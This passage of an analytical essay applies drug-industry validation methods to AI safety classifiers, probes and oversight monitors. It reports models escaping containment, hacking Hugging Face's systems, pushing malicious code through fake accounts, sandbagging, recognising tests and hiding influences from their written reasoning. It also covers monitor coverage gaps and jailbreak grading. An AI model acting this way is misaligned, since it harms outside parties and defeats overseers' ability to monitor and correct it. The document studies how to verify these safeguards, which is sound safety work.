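The old version missed 100 attacks and the new one missed 90. The new version caught 50 attacks that the old one missed, and missed 40 that the old one caught. Only these 90 disagreements affect the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is about √90, or 9.5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 29 fewer misses to 9 more. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept up to 15 more misses, the new version would pass.

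It should still read the 40 attacks that only the new version missed. If they are spread across many styles, they are probably noise. If they all use the same disguise, the update has opened a gap that an attacker could use every time, even though the total number of missed attacks fell.

### Agreeing some changes in advance

US makers of medical devices generally have to submit a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. This would be a heavy burden for a company that retrains its X-ray software every few months.

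The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. It published final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the text that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, a plan describes the changes a company intends to make and the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and it assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the company can then make those changes without a new application for each.

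ICH Q12 gives drug makers a similar tool, the post-approval change management protocol. Lachman Consultants note that most people in the industry already knew it as a comparability protocol. The article *Post-Approval Change Management* adds that under the 2017 draft of Q12, a company could manage most manufacturing and analytical changes within its own quality system, without prior approval.

A predetermined plan would suit a safety classifier well, because its developer knows that new jailbreaks will appear and roughly what it will do about them. The plan might contain the following, with invented numbers:

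- Planned changes: retraining on newly reported jailbreaks, with the same rules, the same type of classifier and the same guarded model, and moving the threshold between 0.6 and 0.8.
- Methods: the side-by-side comparison on 5,000 attacks, four hours of automated red-teaming, a day of shadow deployment on 1% of traffic, and a return to the previous version if the false positive rate doubles.
- Impact: the users likely to see more refusals, and the older attacks that a retrained classifier might stop recognising.

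Anthropic can train and evaluate a new classifier within a few hours, so it could complete a plan like this in a day or two. Any change outside the plan, such as a new model to monitor, would go through ordinary change control.

The main danger is that small losses add up. If each update is allowed to raise the monitor's miss rate by up to 0.3 percentage points over the previous version, ten updates could raise it from 2% to 5% without failing any comparison. The developer should therefore also compare every update with the version that passed the full qualification.

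### Triggers for a monitor

No standard list exists of the changes that should send a monitor back for testing. The grades below are one possible scheme.

| Change | What it affects | Grade | What to repeat before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The balance between misses and false positives | Minor within an agreed range, otherwise moderate | Both error rates, recalculated from stored scores |
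| Retrained classifier | Any decision, including those on old attacks | Moderate | Side-by-side comparison, short red-teaming, brief shadow deployment |
| Amended rules | Which decisions count as errors | Moderate or major | Relabelling of the test sets, then the tests for a retrained classifier |
| New guarded model | The replies, the activations and the harm that a miss can do | Major | Full qualification, including a new probe |
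| New tools | The actions the model can take | Major | The specification, then red-teaming of the new actions |
| New user group | The traffic | Moderate | Shadow deployment on that group, with its own false positive rate |

A new threshold is the easiest change to check because the classifier's scores stay the same. If the monitor works alone, lowering the threshold can't create a new miss, so the developer only has to look for extra false positives. In a two-step system, stored scores aren't always enough, because lowering the probe's threshold sends the larger classifier additional exchanges that it has never scored.

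A rule change can make some of a test set's labels wrong without anyone noticing. If a developer kept the old labels after a change like the one for Fable 5.1, it would count some of the new classifier's correct decisions as misses.

A new user group can be a reason to test again, even when neither the monitor nor the model has changed. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to rate how serious its factory incidents were. At one site, the tool rated every incident medium or low. Its developers had trained it on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words from its training, such as "sterile", and gave a low rating when it didn't find them. The quality team had approved every rating because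 each one looked plausible by itself. Somebody noticed the pattern only after putting a few months of ratings side by side. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

A safety classifier could fail in the same way if a developer trained it on chats with the public and then used it for a customer whose engineers write in abbreviations. It might miss harmful requests because they lacked the usual vocabulary, and shadow deployment wouldn't reveal those misses. The developer should therefore add red-team attacks written in the engineers' style.

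### Why a new model needs a new probe

A text classifier can often monitor a new model with little adjustment, because the new model also produces text. A probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, which change whenever the developer retrains that model.

Suppose a model had only two activations for each token, and the probe multiplied the first by 2, the second by −1, and added the results. On a harmful sentence, the old model's activations are 3 and 1, so the probe's logit is 5, or about a 99% probability of harm. The new model's activations on the same sentence are 1 and 3, so the logit is −1, or about 27%. Real models have thousands of activations, and the new model may have a different number from the old one, in which case the old probe can't run. It is more dangerous if the probe does run and produces scores that look reasonable.

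The developer can reuse its stored, labelled exchanges by passing them through the new model, recording the new activations and training a new probe on them. But an older model wrote the replies in those exchanges, so the qualification should also include replies that the new model wrote.

Other settings depend on the probe too. If a new probe's logits were typically twice as large, its weight in Cunningham and colleagues' combined score would in effect rise from 55% to about 71%. The share of traffic sent to the larger classifier could also shift. If it fell from 5.5% to 2%, the larger classifier might never receive many of the attacks it used to catch, even though it had not changed. The developer has to set the weights and thresholds again, and then qualify the combination.

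Models that share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, are an exception. A probe trained on one should give the same score to the same text on the other. Evidence about the probe could therefore be reused, but not evidence about the traffic, because the two models have very different users.

### When a missed answer is worth more

Even if a new model left the miss rate unchanged, the old evidence might not be enough. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for comparing deployed AI systems, calculates the expected loss from a failure as its probability multiplied by the loss it causes. If a new model's answers are five times as useful to an attacker, the developer has to cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.2% to keep the expected loss the same. By the rule of three, the monitor must then catch 1,500 attacks without a miss, up from 300.

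A better model may also need fewer exchanges to give the same help. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, and a project that took 50 answers from last year's model takes five from this year's. The attacker's expected number of attempts falls from 5,000 to 500. This affects Anthropic's May 2025 argument, which relied on a novice needing dozens of answers over weeks or months.

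For harms that nobody can sensibly price, Abbas and colleagues set a fixed cap on the probability of failure, and savings elsewhere cannot offset a breach. A cap makes sense for weapons, but it should limit the chance that somebody completes a weapons project. A cap on the monitor's misses per exchange would allow more risk each time the model improved.

#### Grading against a stronger model

Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if it extracts at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so the threshold also changes with the model. Suppose the old model, unguarded, scored 10 points for detail on a question and the new one scores 20. The threshold rises from 5 points to 10. A jailbreak that extracts 9 points from the new model would then count as a failure, even though the answer is almost as detailed as the old model's unguarded one.

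A developer could avoid this by also keeping the old pass mark of 5. The jailbreak count would probably rise, but the rise would reflect a real increase in what attackers can get.

#### What a loss of capability protects

Jailbreaks often make a model less capable, which gives the developer some protection even when the monitor fails. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its science scores under these attacks understate how much capability it lost, because each question has four options and guessing alone would give 25%. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4 × score − 1)/3.

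| | Score | Share known, after correcting for guesses | Share of normal knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% | 66% | 100% |
| Milder attack | 49% | 32% | 49% |
| Harsher attack | 32.3% | 10% | 15% |

The model retained about half of its knowledge under the milder attack. It did little better than guessing under the harsher one, so few people would trust it with a dangerous experiment.

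This protection wears off as models improve. Suppose we could measure models' ability on a scale with no upper limit, and that ability doubled every four months. An attack that halved a model's ability would put the attacker about four months behind an ordinary user. An attack that left 15% of the ability would put them about 11 months behind. After that delay, a jailbroken new model would be as capable as the old model was without a jailbreak. If progress were twice as fast, the delays would shrink to about two months and five and a half months.

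The calculation assumes that an attack removes the same share of ability from every model, which is not a safe assumption. A stronger model may be better at following an attacker's awkward instructions while still reasoning well. On the other hand, a multiple-choice test may understate the loss on long practical projects, where errors accumulate. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by running its known jailbreaks on each new model and measuring how much ability remains. If a jailbreak that used to leave 15% of a model's knowledge intact leaves 60% intact in the new model, the developer should treat it as a new and more serious jailbreak.

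#### Harms that nobody had listed

A new ability can also create a kind of harm that the specification doesn't list. Rerunning the qualification tests wouldn't reveal it, because they cover only the listed harms.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server that the company hosted, reached the wider internet, and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. A test environment like this is probably adequate only for a model that can't find new flaws in it.

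A drug maker in this position would go back to stage 1, process design. For a monitor, this means comparing the new model's abilities with the list of harms before repeating any test. If the model can do something dangerous that isn't on the list, the developer has to write new rules, generate new training data and set new limits, because passing every old test would not qualify the monitor for the new harm.

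### Testing time and release intervals

The qualification protocol sketched earlier included 30 days of shadow deployment and 2,000 hours of red-teaming. If the two ran at the same time and nothing failed, the work might take five weeks, including a few days for the report.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between, so a new version came about every 11 weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. If Anthropic tested its monitors only after releasing each model, a five-week qualification would take up nearly half of the model's time as the newest version. At Google's pace, two newer models would be out before the qualification for the first was finished.

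Testing before release would avoid this but delay every model by five weeks. An unreleased model also has no live traffic for a shadow deployment. The developer could send copies of current users' prompts to the new model and discard the replies, but that would take a lot of computation, and some customers' contracts would presumably forbid it. It would also miss whatever people do differently once they have a better model.

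The pace may still be increasing. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Dangerous abilities, such as those in virology, may be improving at a different rate. But if their rate also doubled, a 90-day limit on evidence would allow as much improvement as a 180-day limit used to. A developer could base requalification on ability as well as time, for instance by repeating the full tests whenever a model's success rate on a fixed set of dangerous tasks is 10 percentage points higher than that of the model in the last qualification.

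A developer could also try to shorten the tests by validating its method for building monitors. If it builds a probe the same way for ten successive models and all ten pass, it might argue that the eleventh needs only a brief check. The FDA lets manufacturers draw on experience with similar processes, which gives the argument some support. But ten passes in a row are consistent with a method that fails up to 26% of the time, which is too often to skip the test. The argument is weakest after a jump in capability, because the eleventh model is then least like the other ten.

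Automated red-teaming, which takes a day or two, is a better way to save time. A reasonable compromise might be to require automated attacks and a short human test on every model before release, and the full five-week test only for models that cross an ability threshold. The smaller releases in between would then depend partly on how comparable they are to the last model that passed the full test.

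### How drug regulators treat AI in their own factories

In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates, published draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing. The draft, *Annex 22*, would allow only static, deterministic models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model doesn't learn during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The draft rules out generative AI and large language models for critical work. For other work, qualified staff would have to make sure the output was suitable.

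A company that used a permitted model would have to put the model, the surrounding system and the whole manufacturing process under change control. It would have to evaluate any change to decide whether the model needed retesting, and fully justify a decision not to retest. Most AI developers could adopt that last requirement immediately. It reverses the usual burden by requiring the person who wants to skip a test to explain why in writing.

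Other parts of the draft would be harder for them. Companies would have to record which data they had used for testing, when, and how many times, and keep the people who train a model away from its test data. The draft also recommends against generating test data with AI unless the company can fully justify it, whereas developers of constitutional classifiers routinely use AI to write and vary their test attacks. This is defensible for monitors, since nobody has a large supply of genuine weapons requests, but developers would still need to justify it.

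A developer that retrains its safety classifier every week could still meet the draft's requirement for a static model, because each version stays fixed while it is in use. The developer would treat each retraining as a change. A probe is deterministic if its inputs are. But most constitutional classifiers are themselves language models, which the draft excludes by name.

The exclusion would make little sense for monitors anyway. A drug company that can't use a language model can go back to human inspectors without leaving patients worse off, but a developer that removed an imperfect monitor from a frontier model would leave it with fewer safeguards. The closer equivalent would be to keep the frontier model out of uses where its monitors haven't passed their tests.

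#### The exclusion under review

The annex was still a draft as of 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final document by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the publication date.

The exclusion may be dropped. Respondents to the consultation seemed to support allowing generative AI, and the agency held a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July to gather evidence about guardrails. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions for AI experts, including how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes and which controls would keep their performance "validated over time". An AI developer might want to ask drug regulators almost the same question. The agency also asked whether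 there are critical decisions that no combination of guardrails and oversight could make safe.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues for qualifying a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassessing whenever any of these changes. Regulators, in Drapeau's view, are looking at the wrong unit. Drapeau compares this approach to a test in which the staff of a sterile factory run the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, to see whether anything grows. The people and equipment pass or fail together, however good each is separately.

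For a monitor, the equivalent unit would be one version of the monitor, guarding one version of a model, in one product, for one group of users. Three monitors, four models and three products make 36 combinations even with one group of users, so a developer would need to grade changes and run comparability tests to keep the work manageable.

Drapeau also points out that a company can't control changes it doesn't know about. Many businesses rent a model from an AI developer and add their own monitor. If the developer updates the model, its hidden instructions or its safety systems without notice, the business may keep relying on tests of a combination that no longer exists. To prevent this, it would need a contract that guarantees either advance notice of updates or a version that won't change.

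### VITAL

VITAL, which appeared in November 2026, is the closest published attempt to apply drug-industry validation to language-model systems. Burugupalli and colleagues at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, designed it for AI agents that help plan and run clinical trials. Its treatment of change is useful for safety monitors on frontier models, although it doesn't cover them.

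A company using VITAL first describes the agent's intended use and its risk. It then sets up basic controls, tests the agent's behaviour, including the steps it takes on the way to an answer, and documents the evidence. It calculates the risk score as:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Autonomy is scored from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other three factors are multipliers that start at 1 and rise when mistakes are hard to undo, hard to trace or likely to affect patients. An agent that plans and carries out a study of how common a disease is would score 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25, or 10, which counts as high risk. An agent with a higher score needs deeper testing, closer monitoring and more documentation.

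Burugupalli and colleagues base the autonomy score on what the agent could plausibly do if its controls failed or someone compromised them, not only on what it is allowed to do. This is a good rule for the "new tools" row in the table of triggers. If a developer connects a model to an email account and tells it never to send anything, tests of the monitor should still include attempts by the model to send email.

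In one of the paper's examples, a significant change to the data sources, models, prompts, tools, permissions or intended use can trigger revalidation. A monitor's developer should probably include prompts in its list of triggers, since new standing instructions can alter how a model replies without retraining. Under the paper's sensible test, old evidence can be reused only if the system, data, permissions and acceptance criteria behind it are close enough to those of the system now under review. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, similarly holds that nobody should presume evidence from a robot's earlier configuration is still valid after a material change.

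VITAL's logic is more convincing than its multipliers, which Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge they chose for illustration and did not derive from data. When they tried multipliers with smaller differences between the levels, three of their four examples dropped a category. The disease study's score, for example, fell from 10 to 8.8, which moved it from high to moderate. A developer that graded changes with a similar formula could justify a lighter test by adjusting a multiplier, so it should fix the multipliers before anyone proposes a change.

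## Can the method validate monitors that watch the AI itself?

A developer can test a safety classifier by paying red-teamers to try to defeat it and report when they succeed. An oversight model monitors another AI model for unprompted misbehaviour, which the developer can't produce on demand. The developer can only instruct the monitored model to misbehave, or put it in situations that encourage misbehaviour and wait to see whether any occurs.

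Genuine examples are scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions in those tests said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

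If an oversight model read one transcript from each of these 13 cases and flagged them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 21%. Nine of the 13 transcripts also come from one model attempting one exercise. There may be no real examples of some of the acts that worry developers most, such as an AI quietly sabotaging safety research.

### What can be specified

A specification for an oversight model is easiest to write when the model has to detect actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Two experts reading a log should usually agree on whether an agent copied a file without permission.

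They would agree less often about why it did so. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that predict an outcome (did the agent cheat on a coding task?), a process (was it thinking about weapons?) and an influence (what led it to this answer?). Influence matters when the act looks innocent. A model that gives a wrong answer on a test of dangerous skills may not know the answer, or it may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The answer is the same in both cases, so testers can't label it reliably unless they caused the sandbagging themselves.

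A developer can also specify how quickly a monitor must work and how much computation it may use. In OpenAI's system, probes score every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

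The table shows where evidence for each attribute could come from.

| Attribute | Staged tests | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent activity covered | Little evidence | Good, if the developer has a full list of its agents |
| Time from alert to halt | Good, from drills | Good, from drills and real alerts |
| False positive rate | Rough | Good, if reviewers read the flagged runs |
| Miss rate on misbehaviour that testers ordered | Good | Good, from seeded runs |
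| Miss rate on misbehaviour that the model chose and hid | Weak | Almost none |

Coverage, the share of agent traffic that is monitored, should have its own limit. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If a monitor misses 5% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it checks, and misbehaviour is equally common in the rest, OpenAI would miss about 29% of all misbehaviour at the lower coverage figure and 11% at the higher one. It would then gain more by covering the remaining traffic than by improving the monitor. Anthropic has had gaps too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists an instance in which unrestricted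 agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

### What staged misbehaviour can qualify

The simplest staged test gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret second one, then measures how well a monitor identifies the runs that contain the second. METR's *early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) combined six software tasks with nine side tasks, such as installing a program with a known security flaw. Each monitor gave every run a suspicion score, and METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors given only its actions and outputs flagged the run 52% of the time on average. Monitors that were also given its reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, flagged the run 80% of the time.

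Like a proper qualification measurement, this one has a known number of positives and a fixed false positive rate, and it shows how much one design choice affects performance. But the results would fail any strict criterion. The monitor misses a fifth of staged side tasks and flags one in 20 runs that have no side task, so it can't be the only safeguard on an agent with access to important systems. METR calls the results early and warns that the task set is small.

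The agents in the test also had no special training in concealment, and METR had told them to misbehave. The virus in a viral clearance study may likewise differ from a natural contaminant, but measuring it doesn't change how it behaves.

Testers can instead tempt the agent, for example with a task it can't complete honestly, and see what it does. Any misbehaviour then comes from the model itself. But the cases they collect this way will tend to be the careless ones. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of careless misbehaviour and 40% of careful misbehaviour. If only 5% of the collected cases are careful, the measured miss rate will be 3.9%. If half of the cases in real use are careful, the true rate will be 21%.

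A developer can test the monitor without involving the agent by taking a transcript of honest work and editing a harmful act into it, so the agent has no chance to recognise the test. Edited transcripts take little effort to make, so the developer could have thousands, and they would be a sensible way to check whether an update has made the monitor worse. But the oversight model is also a language model, and might detect that an edited transcript is artificial. The edits also reflect what the tester thinks misbehaviour looks like.

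### How much the reasoning reveals

The rise from 52% to 80% shows how much an oversight model can depend on the agent's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called monitoring this reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that it may be fragile. Results since then have varied with the kind of misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues cite 2025 work in which monitors reading the reasoning very reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks, and other 2025 work with mixed results on sandbagging.

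One explanation was that monitoring fails only when a model doesn't need its reasoning. On an easy question, the model may already have an answer and then write a justification. If it has to work out the answer in writing, the real causes should appear in its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested this with four open models, on tasks that included a difficult medical diagnosis. They gave the models the same cases with and without one fact, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the diagnosis was right.

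Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, must then depend on knowing the patient's sex. If the written reasoning mentions sex as a factor in 1% of correct answers, the monitorability score is 1% divided by 20%, or 0.05. A score of 1 means that the reasoning mentions the influence at least as often as this minimum.

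To ensure the reasoning was necessary, the researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. Even then, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and another clinical fact at least 24%, and these influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning. The models could apparently write out the hard part of the diagnosis but omit that the patient's sex affected the result.

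The tasks were harmless and the models fairly small, so the percentages don't carry over to a frontier agent, but the pattern is still useful for writing a specification. Bürger and colleagues expect a model's reasoning to reveal misbehaviour that takes many steps to work out, such as planning a break-in, unless training has taught the model to hide it. A slight bias, such as reviewing a rival design a little too harshly, needs no such steps, so the reasoning may not reveal it. A developer could therefore qualify a monitor for elaborate schemes and state that the result doesn't cover subtle bias.

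*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for assessing whether a model's reasoning is faithful separately from whether it is monitorable. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict what the model does. Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal a plot, so a developer that needs a monitor to catch plots should measure how often it does so rather than infer this from faithfulness.

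In pharmaceutical terms, readable reasoning is a raw material of the monitor, and its quality can change with each new model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests. A monitor could therefore get worse even if nobody changes it. More hopefully, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers can use further training to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They would have to do this carefully, because penalising a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning also rewards it for misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

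### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a tablet, an AI model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stage of training for the model o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of runs in which o3 remarked on being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though none of the training at that stage had used alignment tests.

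The researchers also studied a wider habit they call metagaming, in which the model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor its behaviour. The model didn't always use obvious words for this. It referred to "watchers" and a "scoreboard", terms the researchers spotted only after extensive manual review. An oversight model told to look for the word "test" would have missed much of this reasoning.

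Such data can be hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in that training stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its metagaming. The company says it is still working on a way to tell which. A drug maker with such a large improvement and two such different explanations for it would have to keep investigating before calling the process controlled.

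XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, and that Anthropic and AISI similarly disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

A model may also reason about how a test will affect it. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites evidence that models sometimes change their behavior because of how it will affect later versions in training. It also cites evidence that some models describe those later versions as their future selves. A model might reason this way to protect goals it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

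This is a new kind of difficulty for process validation. The attackers discussed earlier adapt to a monitor after its release, but a model that reasons like this could adapt during qualification. Its good behaviour in a test would then partly reflect the consequences it expected the test to have. If the model writes such reasoning down, though, a monitor that reads it can at least count how often it occurs.

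### When the expected count is near zero

Once the agents are in use, a developer can look for real misbehaviour, but there may be almost none to find. After discovering the first incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. It first scanned them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

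Four events in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, with a 95% interval from one in 440 million to one in 47 million. The choice of transcripts matters far more than the statistical error, because in most transcripts the model had no opportunity to cause such an event. Anthropic's earlier scan covered hacking tests in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. In AISI's exercise the rate was one in five.

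The search also provides little evidence about its own miss rate. It caught all four known incidents, but that result is consistent with missing up to 53% of such events. The first scan overlooked the fourth incident because the search left out the set of transcripts that contained it. A drug maker would call that an inventory error, and developers can prevent it more easily than they can improve a detector.

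Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a month and serious misbehaviour occurs once in 120 million sessions, or once every ten years on average. A perfect monitor would have about a 90% chance of raising no true alarm in its first year, and a monitor that catches nothing would never raise one. A year without a true alarm is therefore almost no evidence that the monitor works.

Factories that make sterile drugs have the same problem, so they count microbes in the air and on surfaces instead of waiting for a contaminated vial. Developers could similarly chart milder, more frequent behaviour. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01%. At that rate, a million conversations a month would contain about 100 cases, enough for a control chart to show a rise of a third. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the model might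 have stopped metagaming or only stopped writing about it.

Deployment can also expose failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on one problem for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the entire run. The FDA describes the same kind of step when it says that a manufacturer may have to return to design because of production data.

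### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the longest argument any developer has published that its oversight is good enough for now. It says that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in all of its behaviour without the company knowing. If such a model did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies more on the model being safe than on the monitors catching an unsafe one. The report also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

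METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

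METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR assessed an argument and did not test the monitors. If METR is right, nobody has qualified these monitors, and the risk was low for a reason that will stop applying as models improve. The situation resembles that of a drug maker whose product is safe because the dose is too small to hurt anyone, and who plans to raise the dose.

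### OpenAI's containment measures

If a developer can't show that a monitor would catch a determined model, it can limit what the model can reach. OpenAI had strong reasons to try this after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 and expanded its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. On 20 September, a research model still gained limited internet access from a restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

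OpenAI then rebuilt the environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that frontier training now runs offline and that the company had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found several weaknesses, some in machines that engineers had already hardened, and OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the strongest models keep testing the containment and that a central control can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

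Process validation works better for containment than for monitoring, because an escape is a visible event, testers can attempt it thousands of times, and nobody has to judge the model's motives. The halt is easy to qualify too. A developer could order 300 halts at random times, under full load, and require each to finish within 35 seconds. If all 300 succeeded, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. After what happened in September, such drills look more valuable than another benchmark.

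The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic system gives the order. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. The human decision took most of the time in that case, so the automatic stop may matter more than the speed of the switch.

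If the strongest models are used as testers, one could find a way out and not report it, which would make the containment look better than it was. OpenAI could check for this by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the models report, but a model that recognised the planted ones could report only those.

### Are staged tests enough for now?

Anthropic took a position close to "enough for now" in August, when it said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Three points support this position. Recent misbehaviour was easy to see once someone looked, METR agreed that the risk was low, and containment and limited permissions don't depend on knowing a model's reasoning.

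Sceptics reply that no test can validate a monitor against a model that can tell when it is being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests. The Next Web quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as conceding that a model's reasoning is not always an accurate picture of its motives.

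The sceptics are right that nobody has measured the miss rate for misbehaviour that a capable model chose and hid (the last row of the earlier table), and that more staged tests of the present kind won't supply it. But their general claim is too strong, because it assumes that the model can tell tests from real use almost perfectly. Suppose a model would misbehave whenever it thought it was in real use, and mistook a test for real use 1% of the time. In 300 independent tests, it would have a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once. If it made that mistake once in 100,000 tests, the developer would need about 300,000 tests for the same chance.

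A developer can partly measure how recognisable its tests are by giving a separate model a mixture of transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and checking how often it classifies them correctly. If it is right 95% of the time, the tests are too artificial to qualify anything that depends on the agent mistaking them for real use. An accuracy of 52% is close to chance, and the agent probably can't do much better unless it is considerably more capable than the classifying model. The qualification report should include this accuracy alongside the miss rate.

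The first position also needs to define exactly what "for now" means. One workable rule would be to assume that the monitor catches none of the misbehaviour a model deliberately hides, and to give agents only the access that would be tolerable if that were true. An agent that drafts documentation could then run under a monitor with a 20% miss rate on staged tests. The rule would not allow any agent to edit the monitor's code or input logs, however well the monitor had scored. Permission to run an agent would lapse when a new model passed a preset level on tests of planning, concealment or hacking. A model could sandbag those tests too, so the developer should set the level well below the point at which it expects real danger.

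## Who would check the evidence, and who could stop a release?

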